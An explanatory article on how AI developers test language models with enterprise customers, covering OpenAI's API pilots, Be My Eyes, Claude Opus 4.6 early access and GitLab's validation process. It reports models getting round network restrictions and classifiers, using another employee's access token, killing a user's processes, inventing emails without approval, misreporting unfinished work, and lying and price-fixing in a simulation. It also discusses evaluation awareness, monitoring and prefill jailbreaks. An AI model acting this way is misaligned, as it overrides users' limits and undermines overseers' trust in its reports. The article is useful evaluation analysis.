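# Testing language models with enterprise customers before and after release

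## What customer testing is and when it happens

A large language model is a computer system that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write documents and code. With added tools, it can also carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers sell businesses and the public access to their models, and they often let some businesses try a new model before its general release. In customer testing, businesses use a model on their own work, before or after general release, and the developer learns about faults from that use. The testing can involve a few companies or many. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

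Developers' own tests are poor predictors of how models perform in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which models often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

This invented example follows a model through its stages. A law firm with forty lawyers has a client that wants to buy a manufacturer. The manufacturer has 300 supply contracts, and the firm must find every clause that lets a supplier cancel if the manufacturer changes owner. Some of the contracts are crooked scans, some have amendments that contradict the original, and a few are missing their appendices. The firm already pays for a developer's current model, and the developer offers it a week to try the next one.

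### Before any customer sees the model

Training comes first. Engineers collect and clean the text, then run pre-training, which takes weeks or months and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. Much of this step depends on reward signals, which are scores for the model's responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the signals rate them, and an update to the model makes highly rated responses more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if a signal gives points for legal arguments that cite cases, and nobody checks that the cases exist, a model can score well by inventing them.

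While a model is being trained, nobody uses it for real work. Engineers save snapshots of the model at particular points in training and run automated tests on them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company generally tests several snapshots for the most serious risks, then bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and the trend across the snapshots leading up to it.

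Internal use comes next and often overlaps with the later part of training. The main employee uses listed in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) are research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's infrastructure. Researchers disagree on where this stage ends. Some define internal deployment as use by the developing organisation alone, while one definition cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows a few outside experts. Pilot use is a looser and more convenient term for real work done with a model before launch, whether by the developer's staff or outside partners.

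Developers can observe the most during internal use, because the users are their own employees on their own systems. OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, does inside the company, including its written reasoning. An alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) can also block internal use. While monitoring Opus 5, Anthropic caught it trying to get round network restrictions or safeguard classifiers, the separate automated systems that flag or block dangerous requests and responses. More rarely, it tried to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and judged that they served the user's task and no separate goal. Internal monitoring is detailed but covers a narrow range of work, since few people at an AI company handle tasks such as supply contracts.

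Developers also run formal evaluations alongside customer testing. OpenAI's 2025 post lists offline evaluations (fixed sets of tasks, away from live users), informal sessions in which experienced staff try the model, safety evaluations, and red-teaming for its most advanced models. In red-teaming, assigned testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, whereas the law firm would find a fault only in the course of its work. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination (confidently stating false information) more to track progress, but it promised in the same post to treat hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch from then on.

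A contract benchmark at this stage would probably consist of complete, typed contracts with one right answer each. Engineers at the code-hosting company GitHub warn in *How to evaluate LLMs before production* that when test data are cleaner than real data, a strong score may reflect an easier problem. A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. A messy folder of genuine contracts probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, which is one argument for customer testing apart from product quality.

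### From the first customers to everyone

The law firm joins during early access, a short period before launch when chosen customers may use an unreleased model. It is an enterprise customer, meaning an organisation that buys access under a business contract, usually with limits on how the developer may keep and use its data. The length of early access varies, but *Behind the model launch* (2026), Anthropic's account of one such trial, describes a period of days.

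Suppose the firm gets the model on a Monday, eight days before the planned launch. It first runs the model on contracts from a closed matter that its lawyers reviewed by hand last year, so that it has an answer key, and then tries new contracts. No one at the developer could have set up this test. Many firms would insist on zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the developer does not store the customer's prompts and outputs. The developer then learns about a fault mainly if a lawyer notices it and writes it down.

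A single customer also sees too few responses to find rare faults reliably. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 responses, and the firm asked for 3,000 responses during its week, the firm would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing the fault.

In a limited release, the developer launches a model only to organisations it selects and delays or withholds wider availability. These customers may build on the model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* describes a limited release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners in 2026, and OpenAI said it would continue testing with partners during that preview. A developer can also limit access to part of a model. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one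 model with different levels of safeguards, with Fable intended for general use.

General availability is the point from which any eligible customer can use the model. Ordinary software takes longer to reach it. Google's *What are software testing phases and GA?* describes an invitation-only alpha for the company's office products, followed by a broader beta that lasts about six months on average. The law firm's week is very short by comparison, even for a test of a model rather than a whole product.

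After general availability, the developer learns from production traffic (the requests and responses of a model in real use), complaints and product metrics. There is now enough traffic to reveal rare faults, though contracts such as the firm's still prevent the developer from seeing part of it. The developer turns some of this data into tests for the next model. OpenAI used anonymised conversations in which users had flagged factual errors to test GPT-5.5 on similar material. The model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. The second figure is more relevant to a lawyer who has to check a whole memo.

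### Trials, A/B tests, canaries and shadow tests

Developers have several ways to try a new version on live work, and people often use the names loosely. In a customer trial, the customer knows that the model is new, chooses the tasks and describes the results in words. The law firm's week is a trial, so the firm can tell the developer that the model misses cancellation rights when they appear in an appendix, which a score would not reveal.

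An A/B test shows two versions to different users and compares the results. Half the firm's lawyers might get the old model and half the new one, while the developer counts how often each group accepts a suggested edit. OpenAI said in 2025 that its A/B tests gave it aggregate figures on thumbs up or down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. These figures measure what users liked. If a lawyer accepts an edit from the new version because an invented citation looks convincing, the test still counts it as a success.

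In a canary release, engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version and watch for trouble. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to detect gas. If the new version causes problems, engineers route its users back to the old one. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, advises against using the same rollout as an A/B test, because a canary should finish in minutes or hours while an A/B test can need days to gather enough data. Canary releases work well for catching crashes, long delays or a sudden jump in refusals, but poorly for catching a subtle legal mistake that someone finds weeks later.

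In a shadow test, the new version receives a copy of live requests, and the developer records its outputs without showing them to anyone. The lawyers would keep working with the old model. *Shadow Mode and Canary Deployment for ML Models* adds that the shadow version must never write to live databases or cause effects in other systems. This is no obstacle to testing contract summaries, but it is a serious one for an agent, a model with tools that takes many steps by itself, because each step depends on the result of the last. A shadow agent cannot move the firm's files, so the developer has to simulate the result or stop at the first step. A ZDR contract would normally rule out storing the outputs of either kind of test.

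### Quality faults and safety faults

By Thursday the firm has a list of complaints. The summaries are twice as long as anyone wants, and the model has flagged forty harmless clauses. These are quality faults, meaning the work falls short of what the task needs.

A safety fault occurs when the model causes or helps to cause harm, or acts outside the limits that people have set for it. This can happen even when the model does the task well. For example, a lawyer might ask for a backdated amendment that would cheat a supplier out of its right to cancel, and the model might draft it without an error. The lawyer is unlikely to report the fault because he got what he asked for.

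Some faults make the model's work worse and can also cause harm. For example, the model might support a point in a memo with a court decision that does not exist, which is bad legal work and misleads a judge if nobody catches it. Or a law firm could run the model as an agent and ask it to tidy the contract folders but leave the signed originals alone, and the model could delete some of the originals as duplicates. OpenAI tests for this kind of accident by measuring whether a model preserves changes that users have made, and reports that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier versions.

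The line between the two is not sharp, and where a developer draws it can affect whether a fault such as an invented citation is a reason to delay a launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts fabricated information and misleading advice among the risks of AI. In OpenAI's launch process, up to its 2025 post, hallucination tests mostly could not stop a release.

GitHub's engineers treated two kinds of error differently in a tool that looks for passwords and keys left in program code. A false alarm wastes a developer's time, whereas a missed key can let an intruder in. They therefore tried to minimize false alarms while keeping the share of real keys found within a range fixed in advance. The firm could likewise treat the forty harmless flags as a nuisance but a missed cancellation right as a reason to reject the model. GitLab's *Support for features in different stages of development*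 offers a rougher test for software in general, which is whether the company would declare an incident and rush out a fix if the fault appeared after full release. The deleted originals would easily meet that test, but so would some expensive faults that have little to do with safety, such as an outage.

### Why the check comes late

Customers need a nearly finished model to test. A snapshot from the middle of training may not follow instructions reliably or work with the customer's document system, and the customer would waste time on faults that later training would remove. The developer also has good reason to finish its main safety tests before giving outsiders access. As a result, the most realistic testing happens late, when the developer has the least time to act on the results.

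Outside evaluators also have little time before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and the model came out two weeks later, on 23 April. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so there was too little time to repeat it.

If the law firm reports the deleted files on Thursday, the developer still has time by Tuesday to rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, tighten a classifier, switch off file deletion, or go back to an earlier snapshot. It might also manage a short round of extra post-training. But each change to the model itself produces a version that the earlier tests did not cover. For example, SecureBio examined versions that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and it planned to run its tests again. The developer can also postpone the launch,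 but that costs money and disappoints the customers who did not find the fault.

What developers publish about these trials is mostly favourable. OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes a comment from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Harvey's head of applied research calls the model a significant improvement on complex legal tasks and says that it surfaced unsupported assumptions in early testing. Harvey knows the work, but OpenAI chose the comment for an announcement, and the comment includes no count of tasks or faults.

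Customer testing may work as a safety check or mainly as a product trial. A product trial only has to show the firm whether the model is worth buying, but a safety check has to find dangerous faults and get them to the developer while it can still change or stop the release. Whether the law firm's test worked as a safety check would depend on what the developer did between Thursday and Tuesday. Seven documented cases from 2020 to 2026 give some evidence of what real developers did, most of it in the developers' own words.

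## OpenAI's early customer pilots, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI began selling access to its language models in 2020. The year before, it had at first withheld its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for disinformation and that it couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it. Partly for this reason, it offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text through the API to a model on OpenAI's computers and gets text back, so OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model.

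OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for customers it had accepted. OpenAI (2020) explained that it could not anticipate all the technology's consequences and wanted to see what problems arose in real use. Several organisations had already tried the API, including the study platform Quizlet, the forum site Reddit, the legal software company Casetext and the chatbot company Replika, according to VentureBeat. The beta was free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), so the first testers were not yet paying customers.

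### The review of customers' applications

Customers could experiment during the beta, but they needed OpenAI's approval before an application went live. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for developers, an application counted as live once it served the model's outputs to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who skipped the review could lose access without warning, possibly for good.

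OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the company supported the proposed type of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the users would be. Open-endedness was a key factor because an application that lets anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt is much better suited to spam than one that sticks to one topic, limits the length of its answers and has a person check them.

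OpenAI asked applicants on the request form for a video of each feature, at most two minutes long, showing several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. Applicants also gave the maximum length of inputs and outputs and listed precautions such as filters, usage limits and human checks. OpenAI usually replied within two business days. It could catch a badly designed application through this kind of review, but it could not learn what thousands of users would later type, even if the design was good.

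Some kinds of application had little or no chance of approval. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that it banned tools that write tweets and Instagram posts. Other rules from the period appear in threads on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quotes a rule that OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarising tools if they took in no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and used OpenAI's content filter. Another thread, *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, quotes a ban on applications that mislead users into thinking a human is answering.

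OpenAI required chatbots to serve a clear business purpose or have some other clear value to the user. In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer whose game included a chatbot complained that the rules had changed halfway through his work and no longer allowed his application. He suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic conversations to protect its reputation. Another developer in the thread had more sympathy for the rules. His team had built a general-knowledge chatbot without the content filter. It gave good travel advice about Hawaii, but when he asked it, while testing it, whether using certain racist words was racist, it kept answering that it was not.

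OpenAI kept checking applications after approving them. According to its post on GPT-3 apps, it watched for signs of misuse and red-teamed some customers' applications. In 2021 it objected to Project December, a service by the game designer Jason Rohrer that let people build their own chatbots. One man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or close it, and to add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused to add the tool and lost access to the model.

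Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, recalls a more serious case in *Moral hazard*, an essay in DT Next. In the spring of 2021 his team discovered that stories in a customer's text-based role-playing game often turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. The sexual content came from both players and the model. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". His account doesn't name the customer, but the details fit AI Dungeon, the subject of Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

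A customer's live product had exposed a weakness in the model and in OpenAI's filters. After months of debate, OpenAI responded by banning erotic uses of its models for everyone. When it updated its content rules that November, OpenAI (2021) explained that its system could not yet reliably tell harmful adult content from acceptable content.

### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) describes the company's two years of experience deploying its models. Before the API opened, its researchers had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material to sway the public. They had also expected people to write malware with Codex, a model for computer code. OpenAI built its first rules and detection systems around these expectations.

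By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses, and had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common. It also admitted that it had responded slowly to some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

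The post gives no breakdown of these cases, so readers can't tell what share were influence operations. OpenAI could also count only the misuse it detected, and a spammer who sends the same advertisement thousands of times is probably easier to spot than a careful propagandist who asks for a few articles a week. The findings are good evidence that OpenAI had overlooked some common forms of misuse, but weaker evidence that influence operations were rare.

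In one pilot, OpenAI worked with a small number of customers to explore whether it could safely let its models produce longer text. It had limited the length because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, and its reviewers had been asking about this precaution. The limits turned out to have little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger, and a length limit would not stop those.

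OpenAI also found that academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some measured a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although customers asked the model to write text. In response, OpenAI developed its own measures of toxic text and classifiers for content such as hate speech and self-harm. It then used the classifiers to filter the training data of later models.

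### From review to monitoring

OpenAI relaxed its application review in steps. It ended the API waiting list in November 2021 but still reviewed applications before they went live. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch as soon as they submitted a shorter form, provided they followed the rules and sent an identifier for each end user. On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

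OpenAI announced the change to the wider public on 1 March 2023 in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, where it said better automated monitoring had made the review unnecessary. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson gave the second reason that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications.

The review may have had a substantial effect despite a high approval rate. The published rules may have kept the worst applications from reaching a reviewer. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff wrote that the company tried to give feedback when it turned down a request, so some applications may have passed only after their developers made them safer.

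OpenAI probably had a financial motive too. TechCrunch pointed out that the company was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and that an automated system would let it accept more customers with less work for its staff.

On the same day, OpenAI stopped using API data to train or improve its models unless the customer agreed, and it set a default 30-day limit on keeping that data. Before then, according to Gizmodo (2023), OpenAI might have used the data of any customer who had not opted out. The new policy greatly restricted training on customers' traffic at the same time that OpenAI came to depend on monitoring it.

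### The Be My Eyes pilot

That same month OpenAI began a pilot with Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people and people with low vision to sighted volunteers who help them with everyday tasks. The two organisations used GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V) to build a tool, now called Be My AI, that describes pictures users take with their phones.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is the main account of Be My Eyes' pilot of Be My AI, a tool that describes images for blind and low-vision people. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers used it from March to early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. That was enough use to reveal even rare faults, but many testers could not check a description against the picture, so they probably missed some errors.

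Testers reported many errors, including basic mistakes that the model sometimes made with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". One tester said it had told them about a menu item that wasn't on the menu. Testers also noticed that during the trial the model got better at reading printed text and gave more detailed descriptions. OpenAI says that errors became rarer and less severe, but it gives no error rates from the pilot to support this.

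Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. Users could also switch from the AI to a human volunteer at once, for example to check a doubtful description. These precautions lowered the chance that a mistake by the model would hurt someone.

Testers also repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or came across in social media posts. Sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror. OpenAI worried about privacy, biased descriptions and the laws on facial data, and it had trained the model to refuse to identify people or state traits such as age and race. In response to the testers, it began designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces without naming anyone. It had not finished this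 work when it published the system card in September, and it left open whether blind users should get special treatment.

Be My Eyes is best described as a partner, because OpenAI calls the project a collaboration and lists Be My Eyes among its "alpha users", and the system card does not mention either one paying the other. Be My Eyes also had an interest in presenting the work favorably. Its *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer)* (2023) advertised the tool as the first of its kind and opened a waiting list in March, when the pilot had just begun.

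### What red-teamers already knew

According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI had been red-teaming GPT-4, the underlying model, since it finished training in August 2022, about seven months before the pilot. OpenAI later asked outside experts to red-team the vision features. OpenAI does not date their individual findings, so it is often unclear whether a red-teamer or a pilot user saw a fault first.

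The two groups agreed on the most common fault. Red-teamers also found that GPT-4V invented things, stated errors in an authoritative tone and missed text in images, so the false menu item was a new example of a known problem. The warnings about medicines and allergens also match the red-teamers' findings that the model gave inconsistent answers about medical scans and was unreliable at recognising dangerous substances and poisonous foods.

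According to OpenAI, only the experts found certain other faults. The model could confuse left and right in a medical scan, which might lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the body. It gave partly wrong instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid. It praised some lesser-known hate groups when shown their symbols. When a red-teamer showed it several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. Be My Eyes' users had little reason to try most of these things. OpenAI also used examples from the red-teaming to train the model to refuse to make unfounded judgements about people, such as guessing someone's personality from a photo. In OpenAI's own tests afterwards, the model refused all such requests.

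The pilot mainly helped OpenAI understand what people needed. OpenAI already knew that describing faces was risky, but the testers showed how much they lost when the model refused every such request. A red-teamer looking for harmful answers would probably have counted the same refusals as successes.

In a separate trial with more than 1,000 developers and other early users, samples of traffic from July and August 2023 showed OpenAI what people asked for most often. In 20% of the sampled prompts, users wanted a general explanation or description of an image, including answers to questions such as "who is this?" Closer study showed that ordinary users were also asking for medical diagnoses and treatment advice, which OpenAI could not have learned from red-teaming the model for bad medical advice. OpenAI used the data to refine its tests and safeguards.

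### What OpenAI kept and dropped

OpenAI still sometimes releases a model to a small group of users first, as it did with GPT-5.6 in 2026, and it still monitors use for policy violations. It no longer reviews every application, but it has kept prior approval for a few sensitive cases. Under the policies that take effect on 20 November 2026, customers need OpenAI's approval for any use in national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and for any service that gives other people direct access to its models.

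OpenAI's 2026 policies no longer include the old rules about format, such as those that singled out tweet generators. They ban purposes such as spam, fraud and political campaigning, whatever the length of the text. OpenAI has also dropped its general ban on adult content, but still forbids sexual content involving minors and intimate content made without consent.

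## Early access to Claude Opus 4.6 for business customers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, after a small group of business customers had tried it. The account Anthropic published four days later covers four of them: Harvey, which makes legal software; Shopify, which runs a platform for online shops; and Bolt.new and Lovable, whose services build websites and apps from written descriptions. Other companies probably took part, since ITPro quotes a launch comment in which Thomson Reuters describes results from "our testing".

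Anthropic does not say how many days the customers had. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it reports giving one snapshot to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic therefore had a version it was willing to show outsiders twelve days before the launch, though the customers may have started later. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but it gave no formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, and better experiments would have taken too long.

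### How the four companies tested the model

At Harvey, experienced lawyers tried Opus 4.6 on legal tasks while the research team ran BigLaw Bench, the company's own benchmark of legal work. The model scored 90.2%, making it the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, and got perfect scores on 40% of the tasks. If the overall score is a simple average, it averaged about 84% on the rest. A lawyer would want to know whether it lost points for clumsy writing, which is easy to fix, or for missed clauses, which could cost a client a lot of money.

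On launch day, Harvey (2026) reported from its testers' comments that the model no longer opened its final answers with the filler text that earlier Claude models sometimes added. One research answer had more than 120 citations, each linked to a passage in the source material, although Harvey did not report how many it had checked. Harvey also found that the model added unnecessary context when it was unsure. To address this in its own product, Harvey was still adjusting how it used extended thinking, the model's extra reasoning before an answer, for work that needs short answers.

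Bolt.new's engineers set up a Slack channel for the trial but held back their first impressions so that they wouldn't bias one another. This rule is sensible and easy to follow, because an engineer who has just read that a model is brilliant may judge its mistakes less harshly. The engineers still knew which model they were using. The newsletter Every, by contrast, ran a blind writing test for its release-day review, and its team preferred the older Opus 4.5 (Every, 2026).

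By the end of the first day, Bolt.new's engineers had filled a shared document with test apps and observations. They also ran automated tests of build quality, bug fixing, understanding of existing code and visual design. One developer had a faulty chart that the previous model had failed to repair in at least five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The app was sending eight searches at once to an outside service, and some other requests were skipping the code meant to slow them down.

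Shopify's engineers ran the model in planning loops they had already built around Claude, so they could compare it with its predecessor. One of them, Ben Lafferty, asked it to translate a large software library from TypeScript into Ruby. The model first built a way to run the library's existing tests on the new code, then translated almost everything in one go. The tests gave Lafferty an objective check on the translation. He said this was one of the first early access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give.

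Lovable combined benchmarks with what it calls "vibe checks", in which engineers build apps to get a feel for where a model is stronger and where it breaks. Alexandre Pesant, its engineering lead, tried Opus 4.6 on a side project with complicated subway maps and route planning, and it got further than earlier models, which had got stuck. A trial like this can be informative when the tester knows the task well, but it is hard for anyone else to repeat. Lovable (2026) also reported that the model made its service 21% better on its own app-building benchmark, but did not explain what the benchmark measures.

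Some outside test results differed from the customers' impressions. Lafferty said the model was much better at following instructions, and Thomson Reuters praised its work with long documents. But *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on tests of both abilities, and of hallucination, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's own tests on realistic coding tasks supported Lafferty's comment about instructions. The customers' comments are good evidence of how the model performed on the work they tried, but weaker evidence of how it performs in general.

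### What the customers reported to Anthropic

Anthropic claims that early testers' assessments "directly shape" the version it releases. Paulo Arruda, another Shopify engineer, similarly says in the article that Anthropic "listens and iterates" when his team reports a problem. But the article gives no example of a safety fault that a customer found or a change that Anthropic made in response. It is also a marketing page. Anthropic filed an earlier copy under "Product" and ended it with links to its prices and sales team. Anthropic had little reason to describe faults there, so their absence is weak evidence that customers found none.

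Anthropic writes in the system card that it gave earlier versions of Opus 4.6 to "a small set of external customers", who mostly tested capabilities and usability. They reported that the model was surprisingly thorough and resourceful, sometimes more than they wanted, and that it occasionally switched languages unexpectedly. Anthropic does not name these customers, but they probably include some of the companies in the article, which also describes testers working with unfinished models.

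Some testers saw the same resourcefulness as a strength. Bolt, the company behind Bolt.new, asked for a project management tool with task boards, a database and a demo mode. The model built all of it and then added user logins without being asked, which Bolt presented as a sign that the model understood what a real app needs. Arruda was also pleased when he asked the model to move something into another menu and it added details he had not requested.

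An unwanted login page in a test app wastes a few minutes, but the model's resourcefulness caused more serious problems on Anthropic's own systems. When an employee asked it to submit a code change on GitHub and it was not logged in, it found an access token, identified it as another employee's, and used it anyway. In another case, it judged that one process it had started was broken and shut down every process the user had running on that system. Staff also reported that it had destroyed a user's existing changes while working on code.

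Anthropic could see much more of this internal use than of its customers' use. It collected hundreds of observations from employees and had an older Claude model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its report on the customers is two sentences long and gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether customers saw any misuse of access tokens, or whether "unwanted" resourcefulness meant something as mild as an extra login page.

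Language-switching is the most likely example of a fault that customers reported and Anthropic then fixed. In one case, someone wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and an early version replied in Russian. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity in five such conversations and found that the model had guessed each user's native language well before it replied. They attribute the fault to earlier versions, which suggests that it became rarer or disappeared, but they don't say how, or whether customers noticed it before the staff did.

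Separately from the business trial, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on its public website and app in the week of 26 January, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Researchers looked at conversations that users had rated or that classifiers had flagged, and compared them with similar ones from Opus 4.5. Users persuaded Opus 4.6 to cross its ethical limits less often than Opus 4.5, but it more often misrepresented how much of a task it had finished. The researchers then took old conversations in which two other Claude models had misbehaved, and had both Opus models answer each one five times. This time Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work less often than Opus 4.5.

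The results conflict, so it is unclear which model was more honest about unfinished work. Business customers would want to know if a model fails to disclose that work is incomplete, since someone has to catch the gap before the work reaches a client. The four companies' published comments do not mention this problem.

### What Anthropic could change in a few days

The choice of snapshot was probably the easiest thing for Anthropic to change in the last days before the launch. Anthropic had tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found that some were better at biology and others at cybersecurity or working independently. If customers had strongly preferred one snapshot, Anthropic could have released it without training the model again, though it would still have needed full safety results for that snapshot.

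A developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Anthropic found that instructions could partly curb Opus 4.6's overeagerness in coding, and it changed Claude Code accordingly. A company such as Bolt, which runs the model inside its own agent, would have to make a similar change itself. A rewritten prompt is quick to test and easy to undo, but it only works if the model follows it.

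Instructions did not make Opus 4.6 less likely to act without approval when it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's researchers gave it broken or impossible tasks to see whether it would stop and ask. It sometimes made up emails or created missing code repositories without the user's approval. The researchers said this needed more work, but Anthropic judged that the problem was not serious enough to affect its decision to release the model. A lasting fix would probably take further training on similar tasks, followed by new tests to make sure the model hadn't become too cautious in ordinary work.

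A company can also change safeguards outside the model without retraining it. At launch, Anthropic announced six new probes, which are methods of detecting harmful responses, to track cybersecurity misuse. It added them because the model had become better at cybersecurity work, and it did not credit customers with the idea. Anthropic also stopped letting developers write the beginning of the model's answer for it to continue, a feature people had used to get earlier models to comply with harmful requests. Customers whose products used the feature legitimately would have to rewrite that part of them.

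Documentation is the easiest thing to change. Anthropic's launch announcement advises customers who find that the model overthinks to lower its effort setting from high to medium. That may help with the long answers Harvey noticed, but Anthropic does not link the two, and the advice could have come from the experience of its own engineers, who had also been using the model.

Outside testing led more clearly to a warning in the case of Andon Labs, a testing company that had the model run a simulated vending machine business. The model lied to suppliers, tried to fix prices with competitors and told a customer that it would send a refund, then considered not sending it. Its instructions were to do what it took to maximise profits. In the system card, Anthropic warned developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when they tell it to pursue one narrow measure of success.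 Andon Labs was mainly testing what the model could do, so a capability test can expose a safety fault if the tester reads the transcripts and reports what the model did.

Anthropic's claim about customers is plausible, since the customers used earlier versions and could have influenced the choice of snapshot or the final stage of training. But neither the article nor the system card attributes any change in Opus 4.6 to a customer's report.

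### GitLab's procedure for validating a model

Customers decide for themselves whether to put the new model in their products. GitLab, which sells a software development platform with AI features, has published its process in more detail than most. Its AI Framework team looks for promising models. Teams responsible for individual features can also request a model, but they must explain what they want it for, how they would judge it and when they need it.

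GitLab aims to deliver a validation report within five business days for a model from an existing supplier and fifteen for one from a new supplier. It measures its performance against these targets only for open-source models, because it can't control how quickly a commercial developer answers questions.

Legal checks can take longer than the technical work. Before a new company can host the model for customer-facing features on GitLab's website, GitLab must register that company as a sub-processor (a company that handles customers' data on GitLab's behalf), which requires 30 days' notice. GitLab can avoid the wait by using an existing host, but a business that needed a new one could not finish this step in an early access period of a few days.

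GitLab has a five-day "Bridge Process" for urgent cases, but it covers only open-source models. In the first two days, staff run a short set of prompts and review the supplier's terms. In the next two, they run full benchmarks and check whether the model can handle enough traffic. On the fifth day, they decide whether to go ahead. The feature team accepts that the legal department may reject a model that has passed every technical test.

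The report compares the new model with the ones GitLab already uses. Testers measure how soon an answer starts, how long the slowest answers take and what computing hardware the model needs. They rate its cost as about the same as now, two to five times as much, or more than five times as much. They also score quality by feature. They check whether the chat assistant's answers are readable, concise and correct, and whether the tool that fixes security flaws fixes them correctly. After the model goes live, GitLab monitors its reliability and the quality of each feature.

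GitLab's published criteria cover a model's speed, cost and code quality, but include no separate check for whether it uses someone else's access token or helps with a harmful request. A tester might still notice such behaviour, but would have to recognise it as a problem even if the model had completed the task. The feature teams write the test data for their own features and decide whether to use the model, so the checks concentrate on how well those features work.

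### The cost of replacing a model

Customers have good reason to worry about breaking a product that already works. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless.

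Of the respondents who had replaced a model, 55% said the new one initially performed as well as the old one or better. The other 45% either saw performance fall and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. VentureBeat's June surveys in the same series used self-selected samples, and the one on coordinating AI agents had only 101 respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. If the October survey was about the same size, fewer than 50 respondents had replaced a model. Companies that had trouble may also have been more willing to respond.

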